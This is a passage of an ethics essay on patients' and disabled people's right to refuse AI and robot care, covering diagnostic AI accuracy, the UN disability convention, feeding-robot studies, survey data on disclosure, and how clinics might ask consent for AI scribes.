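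When AI takes a visible part in care, the comparison explains why a patient might reasonably want to know about it beforehand. Overlapping surgery fits one common worry about AI especially well. A doctor may sign off on a diagnosis that is mostly the software's, just as a surgeon may be in charge of an operation on paper while someone else does most of it.

The comparison with a trainee fits less well in other ways. A trainee is one person who can leave the room, whereas an LLM may be summarizing the notes, retrieving the guidelines and drafting the treatment options all at once. Temsah and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell when an LLM is taking part and when it is background infrastructure. A textbook is sometimes the better comparison. Patients can't usually forbid their doctor to look something up, and asking an LLM a general question about drug interactions, with no patient information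 in it, is much the same. The textbook comparison fails once the doctor pastes in the patient's history, because that sends the history to a company.

Refusing a trainee and refusing AI also affect different people. A patient who refuses a trainee usually gets a more experienced surgeon, while the trainee and future patients bear the loss. A patient who refuses accurate software may get a worse diagnosis herself, while her doctor gets some practice working without it. So a hospital that lets patients refuse trainees has less reason to worry about future patients when someone refuses AI, but more reason to make sure that this patient knows what she is giving up.

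### Discriminatory refusals

When a patient rejects a nurse because of race, the wrong to the nurse is only one of the hospital's reasons not to honor the refusal. If the other reasons applied to machines, hospitals could also decline to honor refusals of machine care.

The reasons for denying a racist patient's request for a different nurse mostly don't apply to a patient who refuses a robot. A hospital that grants the racist request may break its duties as an employer, and it shows everyone on the ward that it will organize work around prejudice. A robot isn't an employee, and sending it away doesn't mark any group of people as inferior. The patient may have false beliefs about the robot's competence, just as a racist patient has false beliefs about the nurse's. But hospitals routinely let patients act on false beliefs about treatments after trying to correct them, so a false belief alone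 can't justify denying the request.

The burden on staff does carry over. Nurses who lift a patient in place of the robot every day have a legitimate complaint, and a hospital could reasonably offer the patient another method, such as a hoist that a nurse operates by hand.

Some cases involve both kinds of refusal. A man may refuse a washing robot and then refuse the only available nurse because she is Black. The hospital should still take the robot away, but it doesn't have to find him a white nurse, and any delay in his wash is due to his second refusal. If the "machine" a patient rejects is really a remote nurse on a screen, the ordinary rules about refusing human staff apply.

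### When refusing means worse care

A serious objection to honoring refusals is that the patient may do worse. If the software is more accurate than her doctor, a hospital that honors her refusal knowingly gives her a lower chance of a correct diagnosis.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the results. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

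If the results are taken at face value, a patient with one of the very hard cases would give up 47 percentage points of accuracy by insisting on a physician, and an emergency patient would give up 33. Those losses are larger than the benefit of many drugs that doctors would urge a patient to take.

There are several reasons not to take these results at face value. The cases were simulations, and the study did not establish patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas such cases usually go to specialists or teams, whom the study didn't test (Сизов, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, 2026). The study also compared AI with doctors, but a patient who refuses AI is usually choosing between a doctor who uses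 it and one who doesn't. Doctors sometimes overrule software that is right, so she may lose less by refusing than the gap between AI and doctors suggests.

Still, newer models will probably widen the gap, since Сизов reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. Microsoft is also working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. For now, a clinician can honestly tell a patient with a puzzling illness that refusing diagnostic AI will probably lower her chance of a correct diagnosis, but can't say by how much. But a patient who refuses a lifting robot or an AI intake call loses no diagnostic accuracy if a competent person takes over.

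### Unwise choices and their cost to others

The usual reply is that competent patients are allowed to make unwise choices. If a woman may refuse chemotherapy that would probably save her life, it would be odd to require her to accept a program that makes her diagnosis more reliable.

Many people seem to find this persuasive. For *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) ran a small British pilot survey on what ethical guidance for health professionals should contain. Of the 42 respondents, 19 were patients and 13 were health professionals. Eighteen respondents thought it essential to include that patients with capacity can reject AI in their care, nine called this important, six somewhat important and two not important, while five didn't know and two gave no answer. That is solid support, though far more respondents, 39, thought it essential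 to prevent AI from harming patients. Smith and Ives recruited through social media and existing networks and don't claim that the sample is representative, so the respondents' comments are more useful than these figures.

Many respondents would honor even an unwise refusal. One compared patients who reject AI to opponents of vaccines, who might inadvertently make their own care worse. The comparison is a little unfair because an unvaccinated person can infect others, but a patient who rejects AI can still affect other patients by taking up staff time. Suppose a clinic sees 30 patients a day and working without AI adds ten minutes to a consultation. If one patient refuses, the other 29 lose about 20 seconds each, which nobody will notice. If ten refuse, the clinic loses 100 minutes, or five 20-minute appointments. A patient's right to make unwise choices covers what happens to her, but it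 doesn't obviously entitle her to take up other patients' appointments.

Refusal also becomes harder to honor as doctors lose the skills to work without AI. One of Smith and Ives's respondents asked whether patients could still refuse if AI became the normal way to report scans and humans lost the skill or were unavailable. Ploug and Holm cite a study in which primary care physicians reported losing clinical knowledge and confidence after they adopted electronic records. That is weak evidence about diagnostic AI, but it is plausible that a radiologist who hasn't read a scan unaided for five years would be a poor alternative.

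Deskilling makes each refusal riskier for the patient, but it also gives hospitals a reason to welcome some refusals. Software fails, and respondents in the same survey wanted clinicians to stay able to work without it. That takes practice, and clinicians could get some of it by treating patients who want an unaided doctor, provided they are still skilled enough to do so safely.

### A second opinion instead

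Ploug and Holm have come to think that refusal is a rather poor form of protection. A patient who refuses biased software avoids its errors but does nothing to correct them. She also loses whatever good it would have done her, and as AI improves, people will be tempted to stop refusing. They propose a right to a second opinion, with this argument:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
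2. AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate and biased decisions.
3. Informed consent and withdrawing from AI altogether protect people less effectively than a second opinion.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.
5. There are no compelling reasons against introducing the right.
6. So patients should have a right to a second opinion when AI is involved in their care.

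Doctors make mistakes too, so Ploug and Holm need to explain why AI is special. One of their reasons is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. Another is that a fixed model will give the same wrong answer every time it gets the same data, whereas a doctor can reconsider. This is less true of LLMs, which often give different answers when asked the same question again. But repeating the question is still a poor check if most of the answers share the same mistake.

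Ploug and Holm add that the second opinion could come from another AI. This is cheaper than asking a physician, and it could work in an emergency, when there is no time to send the records to another doctor. The two systems must be independent, but Ploug and Holm admit that nobody has worked out what independence requires. Products from different companies may run on the same underlying model. Microsoft, for instance, got its best results with OpenAI's models.

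The third premise is the weak one. It holds for a patient who fears a wrong diagnosis, but not for one who is protesting against AI in medicine, or for one who objects to software handling her records, because two programs now have them. A second opinion also doesn't help someone who doesn't want a robot to wash her.

Ploug and Holm don't offer it as a complete replacement for refusal. In a 2025 commentary, they and three colleagues called for several rights, including rights to an explanation, to a second opinion, and to give or withdraw consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. Ploug and Holm also argue for a right to choose a decision by AI alone when that is likely to bring a better outcome. For hospitals this is the opposite of a refusal, and some patients will want it.

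### A working rule for three cases

Under a reasonable working rule, when a patient refuses, the machine should stop touching her, talking to her or collecting information from her as soon as it safely can, and she shouldn't have to give a reason. The hospital should then provide a person to give any care she would suffer without, in time for it to help. For less important care, the hospital can weigh her wishes against other patients' needs and may ask her to wait.

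If a resident with capacity refuses to let a care robot lift or wash her, staff should take it away and do the job by hand or with ordinary equipment. When staff are busy, she may have to wait half an hour to get up for breakfast, but she shouldn't have to wait that long for the toilet. If helping her without the robot often causes other residents to miss their own care, the home needs more staff or a different schedule, and it shouldn't press her to accept the robot.

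Refusal of an AI intake call is much easier to honor. The clinic needs the information, but a nurse can ask the same questions by telephone. If a clinic makes 100 intake calls a day and ten patients refuse the AI, a nurse could make those ten calls in under two hours, at ten minutes each. Nearly any clinic that can afford the software can afford this staff time. It should therefore honor these refusals in full, and let the patients keep their appointments and their places in the queue.

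Refusals are harder to honor when AI decision support is embedded in clinical systems, and the patient's claim is also weaker. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a paper on AI in a clinical pathway, notes that it is unclear whether patients can refuse to have AI analyze their tissue slides. Professionals have traditionally decided how a laboratory processes samples. A hospital should still switch off any AI that it can safely separate from the patient's care. A doctor can easily refrain from asking an LLM for treatment options, but may be unable to remove a sepsis score from the patient's record.

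Temsah and colleagues suggest a sensible sequence for the conversation. The clinician finds out what the patient objects to, tells her what the AI does and whether her data leaves the hospital, works out which uses are avoidable, explains the alternatives and their drawbacks, and writes down what they agree. If a tool has to stay on, the clinician can offer to examine her and reach a view before looking at its output. This gives her a human judgment, which may be what she wanted, and guards against automation bias. If she wants no software to score her at all, the hospital should tell her plainly that it can't arrange this and help her find somewhere that can, if such a place exists.

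Yu accepts that in an emergency a long discussion could delay treatment, but warns against assuming that clinical safety automatically overrides autonomy. If a sepsis alert goes off for a patient who has refused AI, her nurse shouldn't ignore it, because the patient may be dying. The nurse should examine her and call a physician, who can decide on treatment from her symptoms and test results. If the patient is awake and able to decide, she can still refuse the treatment.

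## Protecting the choice of disabled and older people

A hospital patient who refuses care from a robot usually goes home within days, but someone who needs help to eat, wash and get out of bed faces that choice several times a day, perhaps for the rest of her life. Whoever decides how she gets that help therefore has a lot of control over how she lives.

Disabled people have long argued that the decision should be theirs. Disabled activists started the independent living movement in Berkeley, California, around 1970. In the movement, independence means controlling the help one gets, including who gives it, when and how. A woman who can't move her arms is independent in this sense if she hires her own assistant and tells him to cut the toast smaller. A robot that feeds her at a time an agency picked doesn't make her independent, even though she no longer relies on a human to lift the fork.

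### The UN disability convention

The United Nations' 2006 *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* turned much of that argument into treaty law. Nearly every country has ratified it, though the United States has only signed it. A committee of experts, most of them disabled, monitors the convention and publishes interpretations called general comments, which influence courts but don't bind them.

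Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people an equal right to live in the community and access to support services, including personal assistance. The United Nations' *General comment no. 5 (2017)* defines personal assistance as human support that the disabled person directs, so help from a robot doesn't count. The disabled person decides who provides the service, and how, when and where.

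Under Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, governments have already agreed to give disabled people access to human assistance. This strengthens a disabled person's claim to human care when she refuses a robot, because she is asking for a service she was already due. The main limit is money, since governments may phase in support services as resources allow. But they need a plan for doing so and can't normally take away support that people already have.

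The convention also supports people who want machines. Article 20 requires governments to make assistive technologies available at affordable cost, alongside help from people. A council that refused to consider a feeding robot because carers are cheaper would need to justify that decision.

Article 25 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires health professionals to give disabled people care of the same quality as others receive, on the basis of free and informed consent. A clinician should therefore ask a woman in a wheelchair whether she accepts care from a robot, rather than ask the relative pushing her. If a clinic lets other patients speak to a nurse instead of an AI voice, it should offer a man with Down's syndrome the same choice. The article also requires governments to prevent discriminatory denial of "food and fluids". Since only people who can't feed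 themselves need a feeding robot, a care home that let a resident go hungry for refusing one would probably be discriminating against her.

### Will and preferences

Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means being able to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognizes. Most legal systems make it depend on mental capacity. If a patient fails a test of mental capacity, someone else decides for her, often according to her "best interests".

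The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* rejects this approach. The committee objects that officials apply the test to disabled people in a discriminatory way and presume they can assess the inner workings of someone's mind. It wants governments to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which other people help the disabled person make and communicate her own decision. If nobody can establish what she wants after significant efforts, those helping her should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

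Suppose a man with advanced dementia pushes at a robot that is washing him. If staff think only about his best interests, they may carry on, because his skin is sore and he needs the wash. If they think about his will and preferences, they have to work out what he is objecting to. His daughter may remember that he never let strangers see him undressed. In that case, replacing the robot with a nurse could make things worse, and he might prefer a towel over him. Or he may hate the robot, in which case a familiar carer should take over.

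Support can be as ordinary as letting a woman with a learning disability watch a lifting robot raise a sandbag and then work the controls herself, with her sister there to explain. The committee says that people may refuse such support or change their supporter at any time, and that an unusual way of communicating, even one very few people understand, must not keep anyone from getting it.

Supported decision-making also includes planning ahead. A woman might record a standing refusal to be washed by a robot. In the committee's view, she should choose when the refusal takes effect, so it need not wait until a doctor finds that she has lost mental capacity.

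Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. A manager who bought washing robots to reduce staff costs is therefore a poor choice to interpret what a resident means when she pushes a robot away.

Many countries haven't gone as far as the committee wants. The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales still bases decisions on a person's best interests, although decision-makers must consider the person's wishes. The committee also defines substitute decision-making broadly. Its 2014 text listed three features joined by "and": the law removes someone's legal capacity, others can appoint a decision-maker against her will, and the decision-maker follows her supposed best interests. A correction from the United Nations (2018) changed "and" to "or", so an arrangement with any one of these features counts. The committee has kept to its position since then,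 and a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025), a network of disabled people's organizations, includes a 2025 recommendation that North Korea abolish guardianship and every other form of substituted decision-making.

The committee has said little about what makes an interpretation the "best" one, as Skowron (2019) points out in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*. Skowron argues that "best" can't just mean most accurate. A woman may want to be clean and also want nobody to touch her, and an accurate account of both wishes doesn't tell her carers which to follow. This problem is serious for decisions about surgery, but it is usually smaller when someone refuses a machine, because a person can often do the same job.

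### How much control users want

Feeding robots are a good test of how much control people want over a machine, because the user may want to stop at any bite. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, had two co-authors with quadriplegia, or paralysis affecting all four limbs. One was Tyler Schrenk, who helped design the robot but died before he could try it at home. He had long let only his mother feed him, and he said that with a robot "it would be me feeding me".

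The robot is an arm that holds a fork. The user picks a piece of food on a phone or tablet and the arm skewers it. By default, the arm then waits for the user's command before bringing the food to their mouth. The user can pause the arm at any time, send it back or steer it directly. A separate button stops it in an emergency. The arm also stops by itself if it receives no safety signal for half a second.

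In the first of two studies, six people with motor impairments each used the robot to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. They generally rated it above human caregivers for control over their food and for independence. It was slow: a typical bite took between one and almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Usability grades ranged from F to A+.

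Nanavati and colleagues also found that people who worked the app by voice or with a mouth joystick couldn't use it while chewing or talking. A user like this can't refuse the next forkful through the app while her mouth is full. A robot that waits for her approval is therefore much safer for her than one that continues until she tells it to stop.

For the second study, Jonathan Ko, the other disabled co-author, ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days, according to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). When poor lighting kept the robot from finding his face reliably, he steered it himself because he didn't want it approaching on its own. He called the experience "weirdly empowering". He had hoped to eat while working but couldn't, because the robot needed his attention. He also said he wouldn't use it for every meal, partly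 because it would struggle with foods like ramen.

Some users would rather leave more to the robot. For *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had ten people with mobility impairments try a feeding robot in a laboratory and eight others judge it from videos. Participants showed no statistically significant preference between versions that made some of the decisions and one that asked them to choose how and when it fed them. One man with very limited movement wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else except its speed. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes disabled users who chose to control a robot manually although it took more effort, but that sample was also small.

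So developers should probably let each user choose how much the robot does on its own, as long as the user can always stop it. An accidental stop does little harm during feeding. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments made 100 attempts to eat with a robot, and 99 succeeded. The one failure, a missed spoonful, happened because someone pressed the stop button by accident. This was a false withdrawal, in which the system stops although the user hasn't refused.

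In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six disabled people to imagine an ideal restaurant robot. The participants wanted overall control and a discreet light or sound to warn them before each movement, which would give them a moment to refuse. They imagined human aides working alongside the robot, and one suggested that an aide could correct it when it misunderstood. The paper also describes FEAST, a feeding system that two disabled researchers tried in a five-day home study. Users can create their own gestures to control the robot, so someone who can't speak could choose her own signal to stop.

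These studies are all small, and people who volunteer to try a feeding robot are probably more enthusiastic about robots than most people. The studies are therefore better evidence of what a robot should let its user do than of how many people would want one.

### Privacy and intimate care

Some people want help from a machine because it isn't a person. One participant in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues liked being able to eat alone, without having to talk. Toilets that wash and dry the user already spare some disabled people more intimate help from a carer, and a washing robot might do the same for someone who dreads being washed by a different agency carer every morning.

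There is little evidence about robots for intimate care, and *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) calls for more work on personal hygiene. For *PrioriTouch* (2025), researchers asked people, many of them with disabilities or limited mobility, where on the body they would accept a robot's touch. Respondents mostly chose the hands, arms and back for practical help, and rarely the buttocks or genitals. Many people wouldn't want a nurse to touch them there either, so these answers don't necessarily count against washing robots. The researchers also tested robot bed baths, but with eight people who had no visible mobility limitations and could presumably have washed themselves.

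Acceptance depends on the part of the body as well as the task. A woman who lets a robot wash her back may not want it to wash her anywhere else. The robot may also need cameras, so she might gain privacy from her carers but lose it to the company that handles the images. Robots can intrude even without touching anyone. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) quotes a care home resident who said a robot shouldn't come into the room without permission.

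### The argument over human contact

Ethicists have argued for two decades over whether care robots will make older people lonelier or freer. *In the hands of machines?* (2006), by Robert and Linda Sparrow, argued that robots can't care about anyone and that each task a robot takes over removes a chance for human contact. Even a cleaning robot could make a man lonelier if his longest conversation of the week is with his cleaner.

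Amanda and Noel Sharkey shared this worry in *Granny and the robots* (2012). They added that people may feel like objects when machines lift and wash them. But they thought much depended on who controls the robot, since a robot that an older person controls herself could give her more power over her life.

Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson were more hopeful in *Robot caregivers* (2010). They used the capabilities approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be. A robot might let an older woman do more for herself and free her daughter from heavy or tedious work, so that the daughter visits because she wants to. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argued in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014) that older adults should have the same freedom as younger ones to run their own lives. When that freedom conflicts with safety or social contact, they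 would generally put the older person's choice first. In their view, a man who would rather have a robot than a chatty carer is entitled to one.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Sparrows predicted what care services would do with robots, while Sorell and Draper asked whose choice should count. Both could be right, since a care home could respect every resident's choice to accept a robot, cut its staff each time, and end up with hardly anyone talking to the residents.

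Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, warns that only richer people will be able to choose between human care and care by technology. If a patient accepts a robot because she can't afford anything else, her acceptance is poor evidence that she prefers it.

The main disagreement is therefore about whether people keep their human help when a robot arrives. Jonathan Ko kept his. One caregiver did the laundry during a meal, and Ko also had dinner with a caregiver, each eating their own food. This is roughly what Borenstein and Pearson hoped for, but it lasted five days, and nobody was trying to save money on his care.

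### Accepting one robot and refusing another

Suppose a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis lives at home in England, and her local council pays a carer to spend 14 hours a week feeding her and seven bathing her. The council offers her a robot for each task. She accepts the feeding robot, because she hates having someone watch her chew, but refuses the bathing robot. The council then tells her it will cut all 21 hours, since robots can now do both jobs.

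Under English law, the woman with the two robots may find it hard to keep her carer. When Kensington and Chelsea council decided to stop paying for a night carer who helped Elaine McDonald use a commode, it offered her incontinence pads instead, although she wasn't incontinent. The UK Supreme Court sided with the council in 2011. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found that the council had violated McDonald's rights, but only for about a year, until it properly reassessed her needs.

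A fair service would keep the seven bathing hours, because a robot she has refused saves no time. It also shouldn't make her accept the bathing robot to get the feeding robot. The 2017 general comment says that mandatory packages linking one service to another are incompatible with Article 19. If the council leaves her unwashed until she accepts the robot, her consent won't be free.

It is harder to decide what to do about the 14 feeding hours. Paying for time that nobody needs would be wasteful when another disabled person may have no carer at all, but the robot may not save 14 hours, or any. Suppose the carer used to feed the woman three times a day, for 40 minutes each time. In the first study by Nanavati and colleagues, five of the six people took between 51 and 57 minutes to eat a meal with the robot. An occupational therapist judged that Ko still needed a caregiver on standby when using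 the robot at home. If this woman does too, and her meals take 55 minutes, her carer will have to be there for over 19 hours a week. The carer could use much of that time for laundry or cooking, but the council couldn't safely send the carer home.

The council should therefore keep her hours unchanged for a trial period, perhaps three months, and record how much time the robot frees. The general comment would go further, as it says individualized services must not lead to a smaller budget. That seems too strict if she has more help than she wants, but she should have first claim on any freed hours, which she might use to go out more often. If she agrees to give some up, the council should restore them promptly if the robot breaks down, her condition changes or she changes her mind. Otherwise, accepting a robot becomes a risk, and people will refuse robots they would have liked.

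The council should also ask her whether she wants company. She may be glad to eat alone but still miss talking with the carer, and a separate social visit might suit her better than being fed by a carer did.

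## Telling patients and offering them the choice

A patient can refuse a machine only if she knows about it, and many patients don't. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that only 16% said a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure. Yet over 80% of the physicians who responded to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI professionally. Some may use it only to summarize research, which a patient would hardly think of as AI in her care. But most US hospitals run predictive software on patients' records, so many of the 37% are probably wrong.

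### How many patients object

The share of patients who object to AI depends heavily on the question asked. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in the same Pew survey, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. A Gallup poll seems to have found nearly the reverse. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of US adults would accept AI decisions about their diagnosis and treatment, as long as a clinician could check and overrule them.

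That condition probably explains much of the difference. Pew's respondents were also more open to AI when they could choose to have a human review its work on a particular task. For translation, 52% accepted AI if a human did the final review, 26% accepted it on its own, and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI and 5% would let it decide alone. A patient who says she doesn't want AI may therefore mean that she doesn't want it unsupervised, so a clinic should tell her who checks the AI's work.

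Other polls find a cautious public. In a Stanford-led survey, ARISE's *Your doctor may already be using AI* (2026), about a quarter of US adults were comfortable with providers using AI and nearly a third were neutral. People who had used AI for their own health were much more trusting, though they may have used it because they already trusted it. AuntMinnie's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* reports that 42% of respondents were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), 62.9% of 1,000 adults would trust only a human to adjust their medicines.

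People agree much more that patients should be told about AI. Pew found that 72% think it is "extremely" or "very" important for providers to tell patients about using AI in their care. Asked about particular tasks, 81% said a provider or their office should tell patients about using AI to read scans or make a diagnosis, 72% said so for taking notes, and 56% for scheduling. Pew also found that 63% wanted more say in whether AI is used in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

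In mid-2024, McGhee, Barrett and colleagues surveyed 226 outpatients who were waiting for CT or MRI scans at a center in Alabama (*Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 2025). One question was whether patients should have the right to opt out of medical AI "even if the medical doctors believe it is helpful". Of the 224 who answered, 204 (91.1%) chose "Yes, patients deserve the right to opt-out", two chose no and 18 were unsure. The word "deserve" encourages a yes, and the researchers didn't record how many people declined to take part. Still, the majority is so large that more neutral wording probably wouldn't have changed the overall result.

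About 86% of these patients also wanted AI used on their scans if it could find diseases that would otherwise be missed. But about 66% would not accept a screening scan that only AI had read. So an imaging center that offers an opt-out and still has radiologists read every scan should expect wide support for the opt-out but few patients to use it.

### What patients do when someone asks

Patients may behave differently in a clinic than in a poll, and most of the evidence on this concerns AI scribes. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) studied scribes at NYU Langone, a health system in New York. Of 103 patients, 84 (81.6%) consented when given basic information about the scribe, and 57 (55.3%) consented when given details of its AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

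Those figures apparently come from survey answers rather than observed visits. Lawrence and colleagues observed and interviewed 18 clinicians, but they recruited the patients separately through a commercial research app and paid each $30 to complete a 60-minute survey. All the patients had reported encountering an AI scribe at an earlier visit. The survey covered hypothetical situations as well as real visits, and the brief and expanded explanations were samples. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to one or the other, so the drop may partly reflect the order of the explanations. Someone who has just approved a short explanation may take a longer one as a hint that something is wrong.

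The drop is still worth taking seriously. At least 27 people who agreed after the short explanation didn't agree after the long one, which added details that patients care about. In the same survey, 59% didn't want the scribe's maker to have their data. If a patient would refuse on learning where her recording goes, her agreement after the short explanation doesn't mean much.

Real refusals seem to be far rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, where AI scribes had been used more than 2.5 million times. Fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when the clinic told them about the scribe with a sign or a spoken explanation. A clinic with 1,000 patients would get fewer than five refusals at that rate, compared with about 450 if its patients acted on the answers to NYU's longer explanation.

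A clinic that explains scribes honestly will probably have a refusal rate much nearer to Kaiser's 0.5%, because patients mostly trust their doctors and like to help them. But Kaiser's rate doesn't show that the other 99.5% of patients are happy with scribes. If 5% of patients objected and only one in ten of those noticed the sign and spoke up, the refusal rate would also be 0.5%.

### Whether to mention every use

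Health leaders were still arguing in 2026 about how much to tell patients. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) presents a debate among the chief health information officer of the Boston hospital system Mass General Brigham, the chief executive of the health company K Health, and a cardiologist from ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research.

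The case for disclosing every use of robots or AI is that a hospital can't predict which uses a patient will mind. If software once denied her insurance claim, she may care more about the billing system than about the program that reads her X-ray. A patient who later discovers a use the hospital didn't disclose may also wonder what else it left out.

One argument against telling patients about AI is that it takes time. If staff spent 60 to 90 seconds explaining each of the eight kinds of AI in the AI Now Institute's fictional night shift, every patient would have to listen for eight to twelve minutes, and few would remember much of it. Doctors have also long used computer readings of heart tracings, risk calculators and drug interaction alerts without telling patients, as the physician Sam Ashoo points out in *Disclosure Without Control* (2026). He asks whether adding AI to such tools changes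 anything.

Ashoo quotes a test from Mello and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, under which the duty to notify patients depends on how serious the physical risk is and how much patients can meaningfully do in response. The test sensibly separates a program that influences a cancer diagnosis from one that books appointments. But a hospital largely controls what its patients can do in response. If it offers no alternative to its diagnostic software, the test seems to weaken its duty to tell patients about the software, which gives it an incentive not to offer a choice. It would be better to judge the second factor by what patients could do if the hospital made a reasonable effort to accommodate them.

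A reasonable compromise is to publish a complete list of the AI tools that affect patients, including the one that books appointments, but tell patients in person about only some of them. The list would be on the hospital's website and in print at the front desk. Staff would tell each patient about any machine that will touch her, talk to her or record her, and about software that could change a serious decision. They wouldn't need to mention most of the software that runs in the background, but they should answer honestly if a patient asks about it.

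### What to say, when and who should say it

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a layered explanation that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The patient first learns in one sentence that AI will assist the clinician and that a human remains responsible. She then gets a 30-second summary of what the tool is for, its main limits and any groups it serves less well, with a link to more detail. Next, she explains in her own words what the AI adds and where it falls short, a check called teach-back. She can choose human-only review without penalty.

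Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. Its opening sentence is too vague for a patient to refuse, because it doesn't say what the AI will do. Teach-back is a good way to find out whether a patient's consent is informed. Staff should make sure that a patient who says no knows what she is giving up, but they shouldn't make her prove that she understands before they switch the recorder off.

Nearly all the patients in the NYU survey rated three facts as important to their decision: how the scribe uses the audio, where the audio goes and who can access it. Doctors often couldn't have told them, because many were unsure how the company stored the data. A hospital therefore has to get these answers from its supplier before it asks any patient for consent.

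A doctor could introduce a scribe like this:

> "I'd like to use an app that records us and drafts my notes. I check the draft myself. The recording goes to a company called Norvane, which deletes it after 30 days. If you'd rather not, I'll type the notes, and you'll get the same appointment. Which would you prefer?"

The company is invented, and the doctor should promise the same appointment only if it's true. The last question matters because patients can politely choose either an app or typing, whereas the only polite answer to "Is that okay?" is yes.

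Patients also need to be told if an AI scribe may work less well for them. A patient with a heavy accent asked his doctor at NYU whether the scribe would understand him. The doctor didn't know, so they did without it. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, says that patients from disadvantaged groups or with low literacy are more likely to decline AI scribes, and that the scribes may transcribe their speech less well. Some of these patients may therefore have good reason to refuse.

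It is harder to say who should ask. One NYU physician said, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?", and a patient suggested leaving it to the front desk so that nobody feels pressured. But a receptionist may not be able to answer questions, and patients can easily sign a form sent before the visit without reading it. Some clinicians thought it more open to ask just before pressing "record". Others relied on a gut feeling about which patients wouldn't like the scribe. If they leave it off without asking, they may spare the patient something she dislikes, but they may also guess wrong, and she hasn't had a choice.

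It is probably best to ask patients twice. A few days before the visit, the clinic sends a message that explains the scribe and lets the patient decline with one tap or a phone call, so that she never has to refuse in person. At the visit, the doctor asks whether her answer has changed. Lawrence and colleagues recommend a two-stage process much like this one, with consent to scribes kept separate from the general consent-to-treatment form.

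### Asking first or waiting for an objection

Whether staff ask first (opt-in) or wait for the patient to object (opt-out) matters most for patients who say nothing, perhaps because they didn't read the message, didn't understand it or don't much care. It makes little difference for a patient who has already made up her mind.

Some clinics tell patients about AI without asking their permission. CHCANYS (2025), the association of New York's community health centers, says some providers post a sign in the exam room or waiting room saying they use AI scribes. A sign costs almost nothing, but it doesn't reach a patient who is blind, reads only Bengali or is looking at her phone. Asking first reaches more patients, but those who skip the message lose a tool they might have liked, and a doctor with a full schedule spends part of each visit asking permission. One NYU doctor also found that asking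 made some patients suspicious.

Lawrence and colleagues favor opt-in for scribes. For machine care generally, the choice between opt-in and opt-out should depend on how easily the patient can undo a wrong guess about what they want. Staff should always ask before a robot touches someone, because a patient who discovers during a lift that she hates being lifted by a robot can't undo the experience. They should also ask before recording, because the company will already have received what was said, even if the recording is later deleted. An AI phone call is easier to undo, since the patient loses only a few seconds if the voice says at once that it is AI and offers a person.

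Background decision support is the best candidate for opt-out. A patient who leaves a form blank probably hasn't thought about software that checks her scan, and switching it off for everyone who forgets to reply could lead to missed diagnoses. The hospital should tell her about the software and switch it off on request where it can do so safely.

### A menu of choices

The NYU survey suggests that a single question, such as "Do you consent to the use of AI in your care?", would work badly. Of the 103 patients, 65 were comfortable with an AI scribe for routine notes, 44 with AI help on treatment plans and 31 with AI help on diagnosis. So at least 34 of them accepted AI for notes but not for diagnosis, and they could not have answered the single question accurately with a yes or a no.

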